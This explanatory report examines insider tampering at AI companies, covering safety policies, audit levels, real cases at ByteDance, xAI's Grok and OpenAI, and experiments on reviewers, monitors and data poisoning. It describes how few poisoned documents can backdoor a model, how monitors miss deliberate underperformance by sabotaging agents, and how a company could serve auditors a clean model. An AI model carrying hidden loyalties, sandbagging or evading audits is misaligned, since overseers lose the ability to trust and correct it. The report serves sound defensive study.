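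Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. Its plan for the same threshold is to reach what it calls "eyes on everything", where it would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic sets out such plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

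The recommended controls might stop a chief executive from tampering with an AI system, while the plan would mainly help to detect the tampering. Detection would also depend on who runs the monitoring, and the policy does not specify who would keep the logs or receive an alarm about an executive. If those people reported to the chief executive, he could order them to ignore the alarm.

Staff can report violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, but the board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

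### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI accepts that safeguards must withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. It also requires extra security during development for any model that has reached, or is likely to reach, its Critical level of capability, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises OpenAI for leaving the details of these measures vague or missing, so an outsider cannot tell whether they include a second approver.

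Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Delaney and colleagues cite these measures as a response to misbehaving AI. A DeepMind engineer who altered a model for her own purposes would be a different problem, and monitoring the model's actions might not catch it.

Brundage and colleagues compared the safety policies of several companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and marked information security as fully included. They recorded which risks the policies address but did not test the controls. Their examples of information security risks are the theft of a model and of user data, so a policy could receive this mark even if it does not require two approvals for a change to the weights.

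The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, has published a report on its members' safety measures, but the report leaves out organisational security and risk governance. Brundage and colleagues describe Meta and xAI as less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report on these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company must follow its plan, but neither law sets a minimum standard for what the plan contains. If Larch published a plan that allowed one person to replace the weights, it could let one person do so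 and still be following its plan.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models must protect against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models, and must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. Companies that have not signed must still show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act. Meta was among those that had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

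Signatories must also obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. An evaluation of a model's behaviour might not reveal who can change the model. The AI Office depends largely on the company's description of its own security for that information. Larch's chief executive could approve a description that left out an exception he granted himself.

### Reports on insider risk

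Delaney and colleagues propose a template that would meet the requirements in California, New York and the EU. When reporting on insiders, a company would cover their means, motive and opportunity. These reports would support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

An insider's means are their skills and resources, plus any help from the company's internal models. The company would test whether those models make it easier to build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon than public models do, and whether they refuse harmful requests from authorised staff. These tests are useful against misuse but provide little information about tampering, because a Larch engineer who edits the human ratings needs no help from a model.

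Motive covers background checks, violations of security rules, and the number of people whose behaviour has caused concern. That number is hard to interpret, because if Larch reports that it flagged nobody, it may have trustworthy staff or a programme that fails to detect concerning behaviour. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting cannot catch every foreign agent.

Opportunity is the part most relevant to tampering. The company would report who can query its models, fine-tune them or access their weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. It would also report how it logs these people's work and which sensitive actions need several approvers. It would commission tests in which a simulated insider has support from a foreign intelligence service, and describe any breaches and its response to them.

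Larch's first report would give 5,000, about 200 and 40 as the figures for its levels of access. If the number of people who could overwrite the weights rose from 40 to 70 by the next quarter, a regulator could ask why. Delaney and colleagues want companies to include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any omissions. Larch would therefore have to mention that its eight administrators can delete the logs.

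A serious security incident would prompt a new safety case. If events significantly undermined the existing one, the company would have 14 days to send a comprehensive update.

Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the material on insiders to regulators as a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a detailed account of the controls to avoid them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests. But customers and independent researchers cannot check a confidential annex, so its value depends on whether the regulator has the staff to question it. Secrecy also gives little protection against a senior administrator, who already knows how the controls work.

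In April 2026, this level of reporting on insiders went beyond industry practice. The template also leaves out harm insiders could cause without using their access to internal models. The company writes the report, so a regulator trying to detect a dishonest executive would need some evidence that did not come from the executive.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts get this evidence directly. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much an auditor sees and how confident readers can be in the conclusions. The costs are loose estimates.

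| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and data, records of decisions | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
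| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, and any process or decision | Compromised monitoring, collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might test a version of Larch's model for three weeks and find nothing dangerous, but they would have no reliable way to notice if Larch's head of research had given them a clean version and released a different one.

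AAL-2 auditors would rerun some of Larch's tests and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. They would also use statistical signatures to compare the model they examined with the one that users receive, which could expose the swap by the head of research. They might also find that one engineer can replace the weights without a second approval, even if nobody has yet abused that access.

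The auditors would be less likely to find a change that someone had already made and hidden. Suppose Larch's records contain 1,000 changes, one of them malicious. If the auditors examine 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of picking the malicious one. If the insider had spread the tampering over 20 changes, the chance of picking at least one would be about 65%. The auditors would still have to recognise it as malicious, and they could not pick a change whose record an administrator had deleted.

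AAL-3 auditors could examine all the training data and follow important decisions as the company made them. They would also look for undisclosed training runs using compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its processors. In one of Brundage and colleagues' examples, the auditors conclude that there are no hidden runs above an agreed threshold. An insider who fine-tuned a model on a small set of poisoned examples might stay below that threshold. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden runs. They would use several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers, and test samples of the hardware for tampering.

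Audits at the two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than deception. They are still useful against a single dishonest engineer, because the rest of the company has no reason to mislead the auditors and will want to fix any weakness they find. They are much less useful against an executive who controls what the auditors see. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a reader who believed the company would cheat whenever it could.

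Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they described some recent assessments as meeting AAL-1 and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods. Audits that could address dishonest leadership were therefore still being researched.

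An audit can also be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. Larch might have its public assistant audited while its engineers use a less restricted version internally, or a product manager might change the system prompt a week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, monitor fast-changing parts continuously and downgrade a certificate automatically when the facts behind it change. This would make an unrecorded prompt change easier to catch, provided the monitoring covered what users actually received.

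An auditor with deep access to the weights and training data could leak or steal them, as an insider could. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on secured devices, and that different auditors see different parts. The test environment should also prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests, so that it cannot prepare the model for them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

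### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI companies currently volunteer for outside assessments. They negotiate a separate contract for each one and can influence its timing, scope and publication. The assessors get their funding from a mix of philanthropic grants and payments from the companies. Even an assessor that takes no payment may soften its criticism, because it needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

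Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but not the fear of losing next year's contract. They cite financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as a case where competition for clients led to rubber-stamping. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This works best for tampering that causes visible losses. If Larch's chief executive made the assistant subtly favour his political interests, customers might never notice or make a claim, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for a search. A regulator or an industry-wide levy could fund audits without depending on claims. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these models, because there is little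 evidence on how well the alternatives work.

There are reasons to keep auditing private. Governments may lack the expertise to examine frontier models or be too slow to keep up with them. Companies also have secrets to protect, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry information from one to another. But a regulator could still approve a list of private firms and assign one, instead of letting the audited company choose its own auditor.

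The shortage of auditors is a harder constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI safety. METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, has about 15 to 20. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor paid only by frontier developers, in equal shares, would need at least seven of them as clients to stay under 15%, and there are not many frontier developers.

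Many people with the skills to audit AI companies own shares in them or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and requiring the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees would normally have to wait before auditing their old employer. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, these former employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

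Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, may also request a review at any time.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust has had to approve them. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The policy does not specify who pays the reviewers. Reviewers see almost everything in the report and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. These protections are stronger than those of a review by a firm the chief executive chose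 alone.

The reviewers' main job, however, is to judge Anthropic's written report. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions but does not promise them access to its logs, so they might miss a false statement consistent with the rest of the report. They also receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Their criticism could embarrass Anthropic or change a later decision, but they cannot block a release.

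About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether those procedures worked, so the reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a risk report without finding out whether a tampered model had passed the tests described in it.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is some precedent for a more substantial check. It included evaluation results and information that Anthropic had removed from the public version. But the review concerned what the models might do. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessors generally cannot see a developer's internal processes or governance, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety and security culture.

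They also want someone to check the auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. A similar body for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless or biased work. It would need the power to read full audit reports, because a short public summary could look the same whether the company was well run or the auditor was lenient.

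## Reported cases of insiders and AI companies

Few cases of insiders interfering with AI systems have become public. Most of the details come from the companies involved, prosecutors or anonymous staff. Courts have ruled on two of the tampering cases described here, one at ByteDance and one at another Beijing company.

### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu was an intern for three years at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and worked on its commercial technology team. ByteDance says that in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to disrupt model training in one of the team's research projects because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August. It also informed his university and an industry alliance, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

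The story became public in October 2024, when people on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 processors and caused over $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern but called the figures exaggerated. It said the interference had affected only a research project, not its official projects, online services or large language models. eWeek reports that the company also disputed the scale of the damage in a statement to the BBC.

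ByteDance then sued Tian in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The claim was about a ninth of the rumoured loss. Neither figure is a neutral estimate, since ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public and to claim as much as it could in court.

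Tian at first denied responsibility. A ByteDance insider told Chinese media that Tian had blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. The insider said ByteDance sued because Tian did not accept that he had done anything wrong.

The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian about his new company. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that the court found him in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit all his wages. The payment was about 6% of the damages ByteDance had asked for. Tian now says he was wrong, and admits to shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, a less direct account of the same interview, says instead that he deliberately contaminated other people's training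 to get computing power for himself.

It is therefore fairly clear that Tian interfered with a colleague's work, but much less clear how. Chinese media also reported that he had put destructive code into a shared model, making its results fluctuate for reasons another ByteDance team could not find. If true, this is more worrying than shutting down a program, because a program's owner notices when it stops, but engineers may spend weeks treating unstable results as an ordinary bug.

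ByteDance's public response was mostly about discipline. The response left out how an intern had been able to interfere with other people's training and whether the company had since changed anyone's permissions. A sensible first step at Larch would be to let researchers stop only their own programs and to record who stopped each one.

The penalty of 500,000 yuan, about $75,000 at the exchange rate of the time, also looks small compared with Tian's prospects. A paper he wrote with ByteDance colleagues won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024. By October 2026 his start-up had raised nearly $30 million from investors who valued it at $200 million. Dismissal may deter engineers less if they can easily find another job or funding for a company.

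### Deleted training data in Beijing

A second Chinese case led to a prison sentence. In 2024 an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang joined a department of a Beijing technology company that used AI to make short dramas. That summer the company told the department three times to move its files to another group of servers, and said it would then lose the right to use the old group. Wang confirmed that he had received the message.

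On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old servers anyway, with his old account and password. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), which follows an account by Chinese prosecutors, reports that he found none of his own department's files there. He then used the highest administrator privileges to start deleting the AI games department's files, and went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later and stopped the deletion, but the company had already lost 89 terabytes, including training material and models the department had built itself.

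Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had promised to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computing power, and concluded that he deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. The appeal failed in June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

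The company had a rule about who could use the old servers, but relied on staff to obey it. Disabling the old accounts on the day of the move would have kept Wang out. He could also delete another department's files, which the principle of least privilege is meant to prevent. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, faster monitoring that stopped it within an hour would have saved about 84 of the 89 terabytes.

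### Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help. xAI removed the instruction.

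Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI as saying that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

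xAI restored the earlier prompt, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that it did not disclose who had made the change or how. It also did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok told some users that its instructions had required it to accept the claims as real. This is weak evidence, because chatbots often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

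xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review. And, as The Decoder reports, it would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

The promise of mandatory review suggests that the earlier process relied partly on custom. If the system let an employee deploy a new prompt without a colleague's approval, the review was a rule that staff could ignore, like the Beijing company's instruction to stay off its old servers. At Larch, the serving machines could refuse any prompt that lacks a second person's signature. This would stop an ordinary product manager but not an administrator.

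Users quickly noticed both changes to Grok because they were crude. The February instruction named Musk and Trump, and in May Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction that slightly altered its answers to one kind of question would have been harder to spot.

### What happened after the promises

In early July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

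Many readers blamed that line, but xAI gave a different explanation when it apologised on 12 July. It said old instructions had come back into use because of an update to code that ran before the chatbot's model. One of them was to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours.

Publishing the prompt let anyone see when xAI added and removed the line about political correctness, and question the decision. But readers could not check xAI's explanation because they could not see the code that assembled Grok's full instructions.

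xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time. The monitoring team was supposed to limit this kind of failure, yet xAI said the update was active for sixteen hours, a long time for a chatbot that posts in public. We can't tell from that figure when the team first noticed a problem. Mandatory review may also have failed, or it may have worked as designed and still let through a bad change.

A different problem appeared in the same week, after xAI released its Grok 4 model. When users asked for its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, and it displayed these searches to users. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced the behaviour, found no instruction in the system prompt to do this. He guessed that Grok ran the searches because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

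xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* appears to refer to this case when it mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If xAI's explanation is right, this behaviour came from what the model had learned about its owner and was not planted by an insider. Checking who had approved each prompt change would not have exposed it.

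### What a published prompt can prove

Suppose Larch publishes its assistant's system prompt. A bank that uses the assistant can compare Monday's version with Friday's and see which sentences changed. If an instruction to favour one political party appears, journalists can ask who approved it. Staff who know outsiders will read their changes may also be more careful.

The bank cannot tell from the published file whether Larch's servers use it. An engineer could edit the live prompt and leave the public copy alone. The bank could try to get the assistant to reveal its instructions, and getting the same text in many separate conversations would be some evidence that the text was real. If Larch sold access to the same model, the bank could also run the published prompt on it and compare the answers with the assistant's. Both methods would find large differences more easily than small ones. Attestation,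 in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, is a more direct way to check.

An accurate copy of the prompt doesn't show everything that affects an answer. The software that serves the model may add search results, the user's earlier messages or further instructions. Training also shapes the model, so an insider could hide a political slant in the training examples without changing the prompt.

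The record of past versions has a similar weakness, because the company controls its GitHub page and could remove or rewrite old entries. Outsiders could prove this only for versions they had saved. Publication also does not prove that anyone reviewed a change before it took effect.

### When the owner approves the change

xAI called the changes in February and May unauthorised. If Musk had ordered the same changes and two engineers had approved them, the company could have followed its review process perfectly. An internal approval rule stops employees from acting without permission. It does not limit what the owner may permit.

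Users may care more about the effect than about who authorised it. Someone who asks Grok about a politician gets the same slanted answer whether an engineer inserted the instruction secretly or Musk chose it openly. However, the company can block the engineer's change by requiring a second approval, while the owner's decision is usually subject only to pressure from customers, regulators or the press.

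That pressure depends on disclosure. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with loyalties that a developer states openly, for example in a published description of how its model should behave. A bank can reject an assistant for favouring its owner only if the bank knows about the preference.

There is no public evidence that Musk ordered the changes in February or May. But xAI investigated itself, published little of what it found and did not name the employee who made the May change. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's word that the change was unauthorised, and xAI would have had a reason to blame an employee if Musk had ordered it.

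### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, with planting a hidden audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. The case concerns secrecy, and prosecutors have not accused him of changing a model or its records. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 and was not authorised to enter the room or join meetings there. On 30 September 2026, staff found the recorder behind a television, plugged in and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. Security cameras allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, and prosecutors say he went back on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television.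 Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had reported the device to the FBI and dismissed him.

Prosecutors later made broader claims. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports an allegation that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors also say he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the United States.

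The security cameras are a simple example of independent monitoring, because an engineer could not normally edit their recordings. They seem to have been more useful for finding a suspect than for preventing the act. Nobody appears to have stopped him on his earlier visits, and the investigation began only when staff happened to find the device.

The case also shows how an internal AI tool can help an insider. Alfozan allegedly used one to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives worked. A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express adds that he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An insider who wanted to tamper with a model could ask such a tool who approves a release or where the company keeps its checkpoints. The log of those questions would be useful evidence, provided the insider could not delete it.

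### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices told Reuters that some employees had complained about weak internal security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and had taken their concerns to top executives and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The size and complexity of the code may once have discouraged snooping, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

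This complaint is mainly about permission to read code, which can help an insider find a weak point but does not necessarily include permission to change the code. Another complaint is closer to tampering. Three people said employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models, and that the company did not always check those changes for security problems. An engineer who can alter a test environment may also be able to alter a test's result. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

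Outsiders can also use an employee's access. The security firm Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. One of Reuters' sources said the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

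The staff accounts are anonymous, and OpenAI disputes parts of them. They do not show that anyone tampered with a model, but they suggest that the recorder was not the first sign of a problem with insiders and that a company can receive repeated warnings about its controls without outsiders knowing.

### The NSA's two-person rule

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a similar problem with administrators in 2013, when Edward Snowden copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. Snowden, a contractor, had worked as a system administrator, which gave him wide access with little direct supervision. That June, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. He later said it planned to cut their number by about 90% and automate much of their work.

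The NSA introduced the rule requiring a second administrator to prevent copying, but it would also make it harder to change or delete records secretly. Fewer administrators would be easier to watch.

The NSA carried out these reforms only in part. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the agency had introduced two-person access controls for data centres and machine rooms, but did not consistently lock its server racks and had not effectively reduced the number of users with privileged access. A company that announces a two-person rule may likewise leave a way around it for years, and customers would have no reason to suspect this without an inspection.

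The rule also works only if the two approvals come from two people. According to an NSA memo, a colleague typed his password into Snowden's computer, where Snowden was able to capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If Larch's approvers used passwords alone, an engineer who obtained a colleague's password could give both approvals herself. Hardware keys that each approver carries would make this harder.

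### Volkswagen's emissions tests

These controls would do little against managers who agree to deceive outsiders. In a well-documented example from another industry, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. On ordinary roads, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, including obstruction of justice.

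The regulators' tests were accurate, but the cars behaved differently during them than on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on public roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had used the software.

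An AI company could cheat in a similar way. Larch could send questions from an auditor's account to a clean model and those from other customers to a modified one. To detect this, auditors would need to use ordinary customer accounts that Larch could not link to them, much as the researchers tested cars in normal traffic.

Internal separation of duties offers little protection here. Volkswagen divided work among engineers, managers and lawyers, but people in several of those roles helped develop or conceal the software. Evidence from instruments the company did not control exposed them. The dispute over how far up the company knowledge of the fraud went continued long after the guilty plea.

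### Cases that never become public

The AI incidents described here are a poor sample of all tampering because they include only cases that someone noticed. The Beijing deletion stopped a department's work, and Grok's strange answers appeared in public. A backdoor that favours one customer might cause no visible trouble for years.

Some tampering would probably escape notice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research programme to detect hidden backdoors. Methods that looked for unusual patterns in a model's weights worked best on small models and were much less effective on large ones. Searching for a backdoor's trigger worked better but took far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because the number of possible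 inputs is so large.

Finding hidden behaviour in a model would not show who caused it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that arise without tampering when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data. Someone can exploit these in the same way as a planted backdoor. A company that finds one may not be able to tell whether someone planted it, and so whether to look for the person responsible or fix the data.

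A few news stories are also not enough to calculate a reliable rate of tampering. Suppose that 40 people at Larch can overwrite the weights, and that the company has found no tampering in five years, or 200 person-years. If Larch were certain to detect every incident, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1.5% per person per year. If it would detect only one incident in ten, the limit would rise to about 15%. The clean record could therefore mean that Larch's staff are trustworthy or that its monitoring is poor.

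Public cases may also make controls look less effective than they are. When a reviewer at Larch rejects a malicious change to the prompt, nobody outside the company hears about it. The engineer may claim it was a mistake, and Larch may never find out whether she was telling the truth. If she decides not to submit the change because she expects a colleague to read it, there is no incident to record.

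## Experiments on reviewers, monitors and model auditors

Researchers can plant a flaw and record who finds it, which lets them count the misses that never appear in public cases. They have run such experiments with code reviewers, software that monitors staff, and auditors who examine finished models.

### Reviewing code

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. No developer found all seven of the flaws the researchers knew about, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at the task. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

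Reviewers find more when told what to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 developers. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a checklist made no clear further difference. A second approver at Larch who checks only that a new filter runs may therefore miss a weakness she would have found if asked to look for sabotage.

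Adding reviewers makes it less likely that a flaw will be missed, but a substantial risk can remain. If each reviewer had a one-in-three chance of noticing a particular flaw, and those chances were independent, three reviewers would all miss it about 30% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is often hard for others. The developers in these experiments were also looking for ordinary security mistakes, whereas an insider can choose a flaw that looks like reasonable code.

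In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, Ward, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) had AI agents do machine-learning engineering tasks and secretly sabotage them, for instance by planting backdoors, while other AI models monitored the agents. The monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but worse at noticing when an agent deliberately did poor work. Combining several monitors' outputs helped, but the researchers doubted that monitoring was reliable enough for high-stakes work.

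### Monitoring staff

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the best-known test of insider detection, which used the real computer activity of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. A commercial program on each workstation recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file access, emails, printing and web browsing. An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, then added invented malicious activity to some employees' records, based on known cases of sabotage, fraud and theft.

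The detectors ranked user-days, each covering everything one person did on one day. About 0.08% of user-days contained malicious activity. Among the 50 ranked most suspicious, the share was up to 65 times higher, or about 5%, which means two or three hits and about 47 false alarms.

The same detectors look much better when measured by AUC. Theirs was 0.979, which means that a random malicious user-day had a 97.9% chance of ranking above a random ordinary one. But 5,500 people working 20 days a month produce 110,000 user-days, so about 2,300 ordinary days would still rank above an average malicious one. Ordinary days far outnumber malicious ones, which is also why most alarms were false in the earlier calculation for Larch.

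Two or three hits in 50 may still be useful. The simulated insiders made up about 0.2% of staff, and each was active on roughly eight days a month. An investigator needs to notice only one of those days to start asking questions. A small team can also manage 50 cases a month.

The researchers continued the work for several years, and *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 months of data, into which the red team had inserted 54 instances of 28 scenarios. The researchers combined the rankings of many detectors into one list. Its performance came within 5% of whichever single detector turned out to be best, and it beat detectors built for particular kinds of insider. This matters because a company doesn't know in advance what its insider will do.

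Goldberg and colleagues admit that they could not measure the true false-alarm rate, because they counted all the real employees' activity as innocent without knowing whether it was. The true detection rate is just as uncertain, since the red team's insiders may have been easier or harder to find than real ones.

Larch should expect worse results against tampering. Many of the detectors counted signs of theft, such as files copied to removable drives, emails with attachments and print jobs. A data engineer who adds poisoned examples to a dataset she edits every day may do nothing unusual by these measures. The method that worked best compared each person's activity with their own on other days, so if an insider tampered a little every day, the tampering would become part of her baseline.

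### Searching the training data

The amount of poisoned data an auditor has to find depends on how much an attacker needs to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. This experiment is the source of the earlier figure of 250 documents. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

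The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack did not require more poisoned documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

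Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The rate of weakening varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, so Larch could not count on later training to remove a backdoor.

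These were simple behaviours, and more complicated ones seem to need more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned one model to repeat a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. They also trained models to encourage users towards extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of the relevant kind. This took about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the model when to refuse. A person or program reading that much data would have far more chances to notice something suspicious.

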